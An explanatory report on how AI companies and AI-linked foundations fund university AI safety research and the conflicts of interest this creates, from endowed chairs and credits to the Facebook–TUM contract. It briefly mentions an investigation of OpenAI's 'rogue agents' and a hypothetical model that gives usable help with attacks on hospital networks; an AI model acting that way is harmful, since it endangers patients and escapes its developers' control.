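# University AI safety research and the conflicts of interest created by AI company funding

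## University AI safety groups and why company money creates a conflict of interest

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it happens inside the companies that train those systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Academic AI safety groups also do some of this research. These are university teams of professors, postdoctoral researchers and students who work mainly on preventing harm from advanced AI, through technical or policy work. AI companies support part of what these groups do by funding professorships and student stipends and by providing computing power and access to models. This support creates a conflict of interest because the companies stand to gain or lose a good deal from what the groups find.

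### What the groups do

AI safety research is broad. For its June workshop, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) at Berkeley invited posters on topics including value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people actually want), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), formal verification and AI governance. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, about seven in ten of them in academia. Of these 93, 32 mainly did technical research, 26 studied how AI and society affect each other, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical theory. Most reported working in more than one area.

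Company safety teams do some of the same research. They can study unreleased models and change how the company trains them, but their employer decides what they publish. Independent evaluators, usually nonprofits or government institutes, test particular models or investigate incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one such nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's rogue agents and is funded by a $36m grant.

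University groups tend to take on slower and more open-ended questions, and they train the people other organizations later hire. They usually have much less access to the newest models, but they have a reputation for neutrality. Bo and colleagues interviewed a policy manager at a nonprofit who pays for student fellowships at universities because academic institutions offer ethical oversight and neutral research, while companies have business reasons to make their models look robust.

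### Five groups and their funders

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. It launched with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, Russell already had about $2.1m from other sources, including the US defence research agency DARPA, but would not have announced a centre without substantially more. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a five-year renewal of $11,955,246 in January 2021. By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given over $17.1m, while the next two largest funders listed in EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* had given roughly $0.9m. The centre is still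 active and invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop in June 2026.

Cambridge has two such centres. The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 to study dangers that could end or cripple civilisation, including AI. It had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in October 2016 with a ten-year, £10m grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, according to *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* by Price, its academic director. The grant was originally due to end in October 2026. Both centres now operate within the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. On a fundraising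 page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the University of Cambridge invites partnerships with "philanthropic donors and companies" that share the centre's mission.

The University of York's doctoral training centre in safe AI, by contrast, is publicly funded. The university lists one funder for it, the state research council EPSRC, which has committed £8,050,129 from January 2024 to September 2032.

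Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that up to 2016, 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018, the latter being the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history at the time. Much of this money went unspent. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg worked there and warns that the account is not unbiased, but there is no doubt about the broad sequence, in which the institute closed with millions in the bank because its host stopped supporting it. Its AI governance team had already left the university in 2021 and is now the independent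 nonprofit GovAI, whose alumni moved in 2025 to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

None of the five had an AI company as its main funder. Foundations and the state paid to set up these groups, and company money tends to come later and in smaller amounts, such as funding for a post, a few studentships or a block of computing time. Foundation money can also be linked to AI companies. Stan's report says that the next wave of safety philanthropy is waiting for AI companies to list on the stock market.

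### Why universities take company money

The most obvious reason university groups take company money is cost. Universities have to compete with companies to keep good machine-learning researchers, and computing power is expensive too. Open Philanthropy gave one Berkeley professor's lab $2,587,634 over three years to buy computing power, which is over $860,000 a year, excluding salaries. Not all safety research needs that much. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper can cost under a thousand dollars, while another lost a major grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI that was estimated to cost $300,000.

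Even well-funded university groups depend on AI companies for full access to closed models, whose makers keep the inner workings private. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Researchers at poorer universities often rely on free versions of commercial systems, which a company can slow down or withdraw at any time. A better-funded group can pay for ordinary use, but it still needs the company's permission to examine the model's internal parameters or test a version before release.

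Public grants do not fill the gap. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5bn to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on DeepMind alone. Chesterman and Loy add that recent US experience has shown how a government can use research funding to enforce ideological compliance, so public money can also threaten independence. In Britain, however, Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, reports new state funding for two university AI labs, though officials recognise that the country cannot match the big technology firms in cash or computing.

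In-kind support has now reached a similar scale. On 15 October 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, announced that it would give $50m of computing power a year for five years to AI safety research in Britain, with Imperial College London among the recipients (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). The same month, the British government put £100m into an AI biosecurity lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200m more. The companies' share consists of credits and model access, with no cash, according to Stan (2026) in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The lab is a government project, but universities receive offers of this kind too. Companies that provide such support gain public trust, a higher perceived value, and an early look at future employees.

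### What a conflict of interest is

That last list comes from *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), which also gives a usable definition from a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. A person P has a conflict of interest when P is in a relationship with someone else "requiring P to exercise judgment in the other's behalf" and also has a special interest "tending to interfere with the proper exercise of judgment" on the other person's behalf. An interest here can be "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" that tends to make P's judgment less reliable than usual.

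In this definition, P could be a professor of AI safety, the other party could be the public or a ministry that has asked for advice, and the interest could be next year's grant. The professor can meet the definition without having judged badly. Similarly, a judge whose brother is the defendant has a conflict before hearing any evidence, and still had one even if the verdict turns out to be fair. A conflict of interest is a situation, not a form of misconduct, so an honest researcher can have one, and having one doesn't show that the researcher's findings are wrong.

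A conflict of interest is personal when the researcher has the interest, such as a salary, a consultancy, shares or students to support, and institutional when the university has it, through its gifts, investments, contracts or leaders. An institutional conflict can affect people who have never taken company money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) gives two examples from the University of Toronto. Robert Prichard, a former president of the university and dean of its law faculty, was a director of Imasco, a large tobacco company. When Toronto law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, Imperial Tobacco withheld the money it had regularly given to the law faculty's annual conference. Institutional conflicts are also awkward because the officials who police professors' personal conflicts work for the university that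 has the institutional one.

### Four freedoms

"Independence" is too vague to check, so it helps to split it into four freedoms: to choose the question, choose the method, publish the result, and keep one's job afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, a professor has five doctoral students. An AI company pays three of them through a grant that it renews each June, and it gives the group free use of its newest model. In March, the students find that with a little coaxing, the model gives usable help with attacks on hospital networks.

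The choice of question was under pressure long before March. The group studied this model because it had free access to this model. Testing a rival's system, or asking whether anyone should be selling such systems yet, came with no stipends attached, and nobody at the company had to forbid anything. (Every kind of funder has some of this effect. Sandberg recalls that in the Oxford institute's lean early years its staff might take on less relevant research "just to pay the bills", and the bills then were paying for philosophers, with no AI company in sight.)

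The students next choose a method, which includes deciding what "a little coaxing" means. The model fails if they call it unsafe when one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but it may pass if they set the threshold at one in twenty. An honest researcher could defend either threshold, so a financial interest can influence the choice without anyone noticing, including the researcher.

The professor also has to choose when to publish. They can submit the paper in April, or give the company time to fix the flaw and submit in July, after the grant has come up for renewal. Withholding details of a dangerous flaw until the company has fixed it is often right, but it also gives the professor a convenient reason to wait until after the renewal.

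Tenure protects the professor's job but not the students' jobs. If the company lets the grant lapse in June, it doesn't have to say why, and three people lose their income with no way to show that the paper was the cause. The threat can also come from the employer, as it did in Oxford.

If the professor publishes everything in April and the company still renews the grant, the professor has kept all four freedoms but had a conflict of interest the whole time.

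### Two starting positions

People who favour company support usually begin by arguing that it keeps research relevant. A few firms own the systems that most need outside study, and research on older or smaller models may miss what matters in the new ones. If academics refuse all help from those firms, the research will continue in-house, among people who have a larger conflict of interest because their salaries and shares depend on the product. Several of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed distrusted company research but still valued the companies' talent and their data on how people use AI. One argued that firms doing risky research should become "more academic", which is difficult if academics won't work with them.

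Abdalla and Abdalla argue that governments' reliance on academics to help them regulate AI makes sense only if those academics have no stake in the answer. They argue that industry money biases research whatever the funder intends, though they do not accuse technology companies of deliberately corrupting anyone, since they cannot prove it. Nor do they think peer review solves the problem, because tobacco research was peer reviewed too. They favour cutting or severely limiting such ties over merely disclosing them. The United Nations has since acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel, after the newspaper Byline Times reported members' links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*.

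The tobacco comparison is weakest on access. Anyone could buy a cigarette and test the smoke without asking the manufacturer, so a medical school that refused tobacco money lost only the money. A safety group that refuses an AI company's help may also lose access to the model it studies. Chesterman and Loy put some hope in shared public computing, such as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer and the pilot of a national AI research resource in the United States. These resources could mean the hypothetical professor no longer needs the company's computing credits, but they would not provide access to the company's model.

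## Tracing company money to a university post

An AI company's money can reach a university group as an endowed chair, a post funded for a few years, a gift, a research contract, a student fellowship, computing or model credits, or a grant from a foundation whose wealth depends on AI shares. Who picked the recipient and when the money can stop usually matter more than the size of the sum. A professor whose salary comes from an endowment the company gave ten years ago would have less to fear from that company than one whose grant, however small, comes up for renewal each year.

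### Chairs

To endow a chair, a donor gives the university a single sum, which the university invests, using the income to pay the professor every year. The university normally runs the search, and the post should continue even if the donor loses interest in it.

Google gave the University of Toronto C$10m for a chair in artificial intelligence honouring Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and spent a decade dividing his time between the university and Google. The university added C$10m of its own. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*, the C$20m provides endowed support for one leading researcher, recruited by the university, and additional money for research. The chair is for "curiosity-driven, fundamental research", according to Google's *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s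 Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto*. Neither announcement reserves it for safety research, although the public now knows Hinton best for his warnings about AI.

The matching C$10m doesn't count as Google's money, because Google can't take it back, but Google's offer helped steer it into AI. How much influence the offer had is unclear, because the chair is the first in a wider recruitment programme and Toronto may have wanted an AI professor anyway.

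DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, has paid for chairs at Cambridge, University College London (UCL) and Oxford, but less information about these is public. Only the amount for the Cambridge chair has been published. DeepMind gave nearly £4m, including £3.5m for the post and £290,000 for doctoral places and students from under-represented backgrounds, according to Synced's *Amazon ML Director Begins DeepMind Professorship at Cambridge*, which took the figures from the trade publication NS Tech. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning* calls the money a benefaction and gives no amount. In an earlier notice, the university promised that the department would run the search and that the professor would have full academic freedom. DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, personally supported the professor's fellowship at his old college,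 Queens', according to the college's *The DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*. The university's own pages don't mention his support.

The Cambridge chair may or may not be endowed, since its £3.5m price fits either case. If the university invests the money and draws 4% a year, it gets £140,000 a year, which might pay for one professor indefinitely. If it spends the £3.5m itself at £140,000 a year, with no investment return, the money would last 25 years.

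Research Professional News reported that the DeepMind-funded professor at UCL would set their own research agenda, and that DeepMind would also pay for two postdoctoral researchers and a doctoral student. According to the University of Oxford's *DeepMind funds new post at Oxford University*, the university makes the appointment and the professor chooses what to research. Neither source gives the amount of funding or an end date.

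These chairs are in machine learning or AI generally, and none of the three announcements restricts the holder to safety. Neil Lawrence, the first Cambridge holder, came from Amazon with interests in computational biology, health and developing economies. A holder could presumably work on catastrophic risks, and the announced terms would give DeepMind no way to object. But a university that fills a general AI chair has not necessarily hired a safety researcher, and a safety group in the same department isn't funded by the chair.

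### Fixed-term posts and students

With a term-funded post, a company pays a salary for a fixed period and then decides whether to renew. The two UCL postdoctoral researchers probably hold posts of this kind, since postdoctoral contracts seldom run for more than a few years. DeepMind's UCL package may therefore have funded two junior researchers who need DeepMind's goodwill alongside a professor who doesn't. A news story about "the DeepMind chair" would not distinguish between them.

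Doctoral students are in a similar position, with less bargaining power. Facebook's AI research lab and UCL set up a partnership in which each student had one supervisor at the university and one at the company. The New Statesman reported that Sebastian Riedel defended it by saying that research directions "are not defined by Facebook" and that students published their work. Riedel may well have been right, but he worked for both partners, as a research manager at Facebook's lab and a professor at UCL. In a jointly supervised doctorate, the company can influence which student gets the place, and the money usually lasts three or four years. A student who falls out with the company halfway through can't easily start again.

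Students are also cheap to support. At Cambridge, the £290,000 for students was about 8% of the money whose use NS Tech reported. Funding students is probably the best value for a company that wants to meet future employees.

### Gifts and research contracts

In principle, a gift comes with no promised result, while a sponsored research agreement is a contract for specified work that gives the company defined rights. In practice, the categories overlap. Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, reported that Google had made a "long-term research agreement" with the university's Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The agreement included support for a postdoctoral fellowship and an "unrestricted grant", although the grant was for responsible AI, health care and sustainability. The deal therefore combined a gift, a term-funded post and possibly a contract.

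*How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams, 2019) reports that DeepMind said it had supported Oxford through several "unrestricted donations". Yet DeepMind's website tied its funding of the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, to one project on explainable and accountable algorithms. These descriptions can both be true, because a gift may have a stated purpose without a promised result. But even an unrestricted donation leaves doubt about the choice of research question, because a company doesn't need restrictions if it funds people who already study the subject it prefers. Facebook's $7.5m for an AI ethics centre in Munich raises the same issue on a larger scale.

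Google told Williams that it offered grants only "for discrete pieces of research" and that grantees often published work it disagreed with. This is an argument for funding specific projects rather than giving general support, since a researcher who finishes a project owes nothing further. But researchers who rely on project grants must keep applying for new ones.

Anthropic has the largest recent fund for specified projects. In June 2026 it announced $200m for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy but gave few details, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The details followed in July. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, most projects should cost $5m to $30m, and the fund won't directly support anything under $1m, according to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research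 Fund* (2026). At $5m to $30m each, $200m would pay for about seven to forty projects. The fund's smaller predecessor offered awards of $10,000 to $50,000 and asked for findings within six months, according to Anthropic. The company's in-house economists were to choose 20 to 50 winners and give them free use of its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*.

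The fund's five priority areas are AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, workers' stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment. None of this is safety research in the sense of preventing harm from the AI systems themselves, but it shows how a funder can shape a field without influencing a study's results. The fund supports tests of interventions that Anthropic had proposed in a policy framework a month earlier. If an economist ran a rigorous trial of one of those proposals and found that it failed, Anthropic would still have helped decide that this policy was worth spending several million dollars to study. The company does accept proposals outside its priority areas, which limits this influence, but it says it is more likely to fund those within them.

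Some companies instead fund research through a public agency. In 2019, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each committed up to $10m over three years to research on fairness in AI. Companies also back the Alignment Project, a British government fund for safety research. The agency can pick the recipients, so researchers don't have to please the company directly, but the company has still helped choose the subject.

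### Computing and model credits

Credits let a group use a company's computers or models up to a stated value. They usually expire, and the company sets the price used to value them.

OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium mixes cash with credits. In *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), OpenAI promised $50m in research grants, computing funds and model access to 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford, Duke and the Boston Public Library. An equal split would give each about $3.3m, but OpenAI did not publish how much each would receive or how much would be cash rather than credits. The second omission matters more because a university can spend OpenAI credits only with OpenAI, whereas it can spend cash on a rival's model, a chair or a lawyer.

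Most of the listed uses have nothing to do with safety. Oxford's Bodleian Library is transcribing rare texts, Texas A&M is teaching people to use generative AI, and Ohio State is working on health, farming and manufacturing. The closest to safety work is at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, where researchers hope to diagnose rare diseases faster and to improve how well AI fits human values in medical decisions. MIT's students and staff may train and adapt their own models, which could include models for safety research.

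Anthropic offers scientists studying rare genetic diseases a smaller amount on clearer terms: up to $50,000 in credits for its Claude models over six months. That isn't safety research either. Nvidia's $50m a year of computing for British groups is explicitly for safety, so computing and credits can support safety research or other work. This kind of support can end quickly, and a group that has built its experiments around one company's model must then pay, switch models or stop.

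### Foundations whose wealth depends on AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a stake in the company that OpenAI valued at $130bn in October 2025. In March 2026 the foundation promised to spend at least $1bn over the following year on disease research, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience. Part of the resilience money is for safety, and Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* lists independent testing, stronger industry standards and "foundational research" into avoiding or detecting safety problems. It gives no amount for this work, and the resilience programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on children.

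A university group funded by the OpenAI Foundation should treat the money as close to company money. The foundation's wealth is a share in OpenAI, its board governs OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. The foundation is also new to grantmaking on this scale, so there is little record of how it treats grantees who embarrass the company. Its 2024 tax filing listed $7.6m in grants (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*).

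The connection is more distant in a second gift linked to Hinton. *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (University of Toronto, 2026) reports that the Good Ventures foundation gave the university US$700,000 in January 2026 for his AI safety work. This is roughly a tenth of what Google paid towards the chair that carries his name. The money supports Hinton's public advocacy, such as speaking at events and explaining the risks, so it isn't research funding in the ordinary sense. Google's gift therefore pays for general AI research and Good Ventures' gift pays for safety advocacy, but neither is earmarked for safety research.

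Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, use Good Ventures to give away the fortune he made as a co-founder of Facebook. Facebook is now Meta, which trains advanced models, so both Toronto gifts can be traced back to an AI company. But Google decided to fund the chair, whereas Meta could not cancel the Good Ventures gift and gets no professor with its name in the title.

Good Ventures works with Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker behind most of the money at Berkeley's safety centre. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Good Ventures among the bodies that award the grants it recommends. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, said in *Governance* that Tuna and Moskovitz accounted for most of its grantmaking and covered its running costs. Other donors now matter more. Coefficient Giving directed over $1bn in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and Tuna told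 Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that over $200m of that, about a fifth, came from other donors.

That fifth could grow a great deal. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) interviewed Alexander Berger, who discussed a projection that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would add around $40bn a year to American philanthropy. Smith described Coefficient Giving as one of the two vehicles likely to handle the most of this money. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come, because the Anthropic donors will each decide for themselves. Stan concluded that outside scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations.

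Anthropic has since listed. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, closing the sale on 20 November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, followed the charitable money that depends on those shares:

- A company-owned Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74bn on 23 November. It has announced no timetable for giving anything away.
- Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23bn, which Anthropic matches one-for-one or three-for-one depending on how long they have worked there.
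- The seven founders have promised 80% of their personal shares, worth $112bn at the listing price. The share prospectus calls these promises voluntary and revocable.

The fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth about $156bn on the first day of trading, at $95 a share, and about $144bn four days later, at $87.64. The total fell only because the share price did. Little of this money is available yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). No one has said how much will go to safety research, let alone to universities.

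So Stan's conclusion applies much better to the hoped-for growth in safety funding than to existing funding, most of which came from a social media fortune. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety at over $580m, including $30m to OpenAI in 2017.

Critics also point to family ties. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and once sat on OpenAI's board. He is married to Daniela Amodei, and a company spokesperson confirmed that he joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Amodei as president, co-founder and chair of the board. She is also one of the seven founders whose joint company was to hold 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote after the listing, and she has shares of her own to give away under the founders' pledge. Coefficient Giving lists the members of two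 boards, and Karnofsky is on neither. Tuna, Moskovitz and Berger sit on both, Elie Hassenfeld on one and Rakesh Mehta on the other. The documents therefore show a strong family tie between Anthropic and a co-founder of the grantmaker, but no formal role for him in governing it today. They would not show any influence through friendships or informal advice.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list family, close friends, past employers and financial interests. The organization's lawyers can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. The policy also bans staff from trading shares on a restricted list. It applies to team members, so it doesn't cover a donor who holds a billion dollars of Anthropic stock.

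It is not yet known whether such donors would steer money away from Anthropic's critics. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A grantmaker could turn down a protest group for many reasons, and the refusal alone doesn't show which applied. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.) Recipients already differ in whose money they accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, takes none from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large labs.

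### Where the records are

No single register covers all these routes, so it is quickest to start with the record most likely to exist and then look for what it leaves out.

| Route | Record to try first | What it often omits |
|---|---|---|
| Endowed chair | University donation page or donor's announcement | The amount, and whether the capital has all arrived |
| Term-funded post | Job advertisement or the holder's CV | The renewal date |
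| Unrestricted gift | Freedom of information request | What the donor and the professor discussed beforehand |
| Sponsored research agreement | Acknowledgements in the papers | The company's rights over the work |
| Student fellowship | Student's CV or thesis acknowledgements | Who chose the student |
| Computing or model credits | Acknowledgements in the papers | Cash value and expiry date |
| Foundation grant | The foundation's grant database or tax filing | Where the foundation's wealth comes from |

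Freedom of information laws cover British universities and public universities in many other places, but generally not private American ones. Williams used requests under these laws to find that Oxford had received at least £17m from Google over five years, much of it for technical research. Oxford also confirmed that it had turned down no offer from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft in that period. The Oxford Internet Institute publishes the names of its corporate supporters but would not say how much its individual Google grants were worth.

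Acknowledgements in papers are less complete. Williams identified two papers on algorithmic accountability by institute researchers whose work DeepMind was funding, and neither mentioned the company. The institute presented four articles that named Google or DeepMind, all from April 2019 or later, and pointed out that some of the researchers' recent papers criticised the industry. A missing acknowledgement in one paper therefore proves little, and it is worth reading several papers from before and after the grant.

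American tax filings are a good way to trace grants from foundations, which must list them, but a poor way to trace gifts from rich individuals. Many employees give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that makes grants on the donor's suggestion. The charity's filing lists the recipient but not the donor who suggested the grant. If Anthropic's staff start supporting university groups this way, a reader may have to ask a group directly who funded it.

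CVs and staff profiles show company ties that don't involve donations. Toronto's announcement of the Good Ventures gift quotes Roger Grosse, who is both a computer science professor there and a member of Anthropic's alignment team. A search of Toronto's donors would not reveal this dual appointment.

Groups that trace company money also have funders. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog, identified 329 papers on policy questions that Google had funded in some way. It later emerged that the watchdog had taken money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court. Readers could still check the list paper by paper, which is one reason to prefer investigations that publish their records.

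### Working out the withdrawable share

Once the amounts are known, it helps to calculate the percentage of a group's resources that a company has paid for, and the withdrawable share, which is the percentage of the group's yearly resources that the company could stop providing within a year.

| Source of the group's yearly $2m | Amount | Did the company pay for it? | Could the company end it within a year? |
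|---|---|---|---|
| Income from the company's completed endowment | $800,000 | Yes | No |
| Public grants | $600,000 | No | No |
| The company's yearly gift | $400,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The company's credits | $200,000 | Yes | Yes |

The company paid for $1.4m of the $2m, or 70%. It could withdraw $600,000, or 30%.

The 70% figure shows how far the group owes its existence to the company. That affects why the university has this group and not one studying, say, competition law, and whether the public will see the group as independent. The 30% figure shows how much the company could harm the group next year if it published something the company strongly objected to. Quoting only the 70% would make the group look more exposed than it is, and quoting only the 30% would leave out the company's role in building it.

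The withdrawable share depends on whether the gift is completed. If the company were paying the $800,000 in yearly instalments that it could stop, or if the gift agreement let it take its capital back at short notice, the share would rise to 70% with no change in the group's budget.

The value of the credits is less certain than the other figures. If the group would have paid only $100,000 for them, its resources are worth $1.9m and the withdrawable share falls to about 26%. But if the credits are the group's only access to the company's newest model, even $200,000 understates the loss.

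An average also doesn't show who would be hurt if the company withdrew its funding. If the yearly gift makes up 30% of the group's resources but pays all the doctoral students, the company can end every student's income by withdrawing it. The company's share of funding is therefore also worth calculating for junior staff alone.

The withdrawable share measures what a group could lose, but people are also influenced by what they hope to gain. A group with no company money has a withdrawable share of zero, even while its director is asking an AI company for a $20m endowment. A grant from a foundation that holds AI shares also counts as zero because the company can't cancel it, although a fall in the share price might shrink the next grant. A careful reader would list pending requests and foundation grants next to the percentage, with the name of whoever decides on each.

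## Reading the agreement behind a chair, grant or access programme

A funding agreement determines what the funder can do if it dislikes a group's work. Most of these agreements are confidential, so outsiders usually see only an announcement in which the company and the university promise independent research. At the Technical University of Munich (TUM), however, parts of the contract leaked, so outsiders can compare those terms with the promises.

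### Facebook's contract in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised TUM $7.5m over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. The institute's planned subjects included safety, privacy and fairness, so its work overlaps with that of academic AI safety groups. TUM's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* put the sum at €6.5m and called it a "financial gift" made "without further specifications".

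According to Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), the institute's director, Christoph Lütge, said that "clear statements" on paper left it "entirely free" to choose its research, and that he would have refused the money otherwise. Facebook told Williams (*Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new*, 2019) that the institute would not have to report to it on how it chose or published its work. The university said Facebook would not sit on any of its advisory boards.

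Lütge also argued that funding only temporary posts protected the institute. The money was for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, not new permanent professorships. He said this reduced the pressure to win a second grant, and therefore to avoid antagonising Facebook. This is a fair point about the university, which would have to keep paying a permanent professor after the five-year grant ended but owes temporary staff nothing once their contracts end. The argument is weaker for the students and postdocs themselves, who have no tenure and may want another contract from the same source. It also assumes that all five years of money will arrive.

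Politicians tried to find out what Facebook had agreed to. In January 2019, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked how TUM would keep the institute independent. The state's science ministry replied that Facebook had set no conditions and could not influence the institute (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019). In February, the federal government told parliament that it had no details of the agreement and that protecting academic freedom was the university's job (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, 2019). In April, a committee of the Bavarian parliament backed a motion on the partnership, amended to request information in writing as well as orally (Bayerischer Landtag, *Zusammenarbeit der TU München mit Facebook*, 2019).

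Osgyan asked again in July, about the wording of the contract. The ministry admitted that it did not have the exact text, but repeated that any influence by Facebook was ruled out and cited TUM's claim that the money came without conditions (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). The government's assurance therefore added nothing to that of the university, which was a party to the contract.

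On 11 December 2019 the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich daily, reported on TUM's contract with Facebook. A week later Osgyan (2019), in *Kooperation zwischen der Technischen Universität München und Facebook*, noted that a "Gift Letter" and a "Research and Development Agreement" had apparently leaked. According to the German press reports, Facebook could stop paying at any time after a first instalment, reportedly $1.5m. The contract also named Lütge as director, and TUM needed Facebook's written approval to appoint anyone else. Kayser-Bril, in *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, describes a narrower right to withhold money from year to year if Facebook disliked the institute's personnel.

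On the broader reading, Facebook had committed only $1.5m of the $7.5m it announced and could decide over time whether to pay the rest. If the institute had no other income, its withdrawable share was 100%. The centre that housed it was much safer because it had 58 academic staff and four professorships before Facebook's money came.

Naming the director can be innocent. Research grants often name the person in charge because the funder is paying for that person's expertise, and Facebook's public announcement had named Lütge too. But the announcement didn't mention that Facebook could block a successor. That power could matter even in a dispute unrelated to Facebook. In 2021 the Bavarian government dismissed Lütge from the state's ethics council after he publicly criticised COVID lockdowns. If TUM had wanted a new director then, it would have needed Facebook's consent.

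The reported terms include no instructions on what to study, so Lütge may have been right that the institute could choose its research. The phrase "without further specifications" is harder to defend, because the contract specified who would run the institute. Lütge's own job was fairly safe because he had held an endowed chair at TUM since 2010. Facebook's right to stop funding mainly threatened the temporary staff, whose posts he had described as a protection.

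There are no reports of Facebook using that right. *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, July 2021) still described the grant as $7.5m for five years of research and mentioned no cut. Neither side appears to have published a record of the payments, so it is unclear whether all the money arrived. Even full payment wouldn't show whether the grant influenced the research, because Facebook might have liked the research or the institute might have taken care not to upset Facebook.

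### The clauses that matter most

Seven clauses largely determine how much influence a funder has. The weak versions below leave researchers exposed, and the strong ones protect them.

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version | Freedom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The funder names the post-holder or must approve a successor | The university appoints and replaces the post-holder by its usual procedure | Keeping one's job |
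| Topic | The funder approves each project | The post-holder chooses projects within a broad field | Choosing the question |
| Payment | The funder may stop at any time | The funder pays in advance, or may stop only for listed causes such as fraud | Keeping one's job |
| Publication | The funder must consent, or may delay without limit | The funder may comment for 30 days, and then the researchers decide | Publishing the result |
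| Ownership | The funder owns the data, code and results | The university owns them and gives the funder a licence | Choosing the method and publishing the result |
| Confidentiality | Anything the funder marks as confidential stays secret | Only listed items stay secret, for a fixed period | Publishing the result |
| Openness | The agreement itself is secret | The university publishes the agreement, minus any trade secrets | All four, because outsiders can check the other clauses |

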